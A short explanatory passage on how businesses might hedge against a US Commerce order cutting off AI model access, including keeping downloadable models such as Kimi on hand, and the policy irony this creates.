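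Digital Applied (2026) advised businesses to treat a regulatory shutdown as a separate risk and to keep a tested substitute ready. For an American company, a model from another lab will usually do. A foreign company has to consider that Commerce could send OpenAI or Google the same letter. Its safest backup is a model it has already downloaded and can run on its own computers, because the US government can't turn it off. Many of the best such models are Chinese, including Kimi, so the order gave companies in allied countries a reason to keep a Chinese model on hand, even though it was meant to keep American technology away from China's military.
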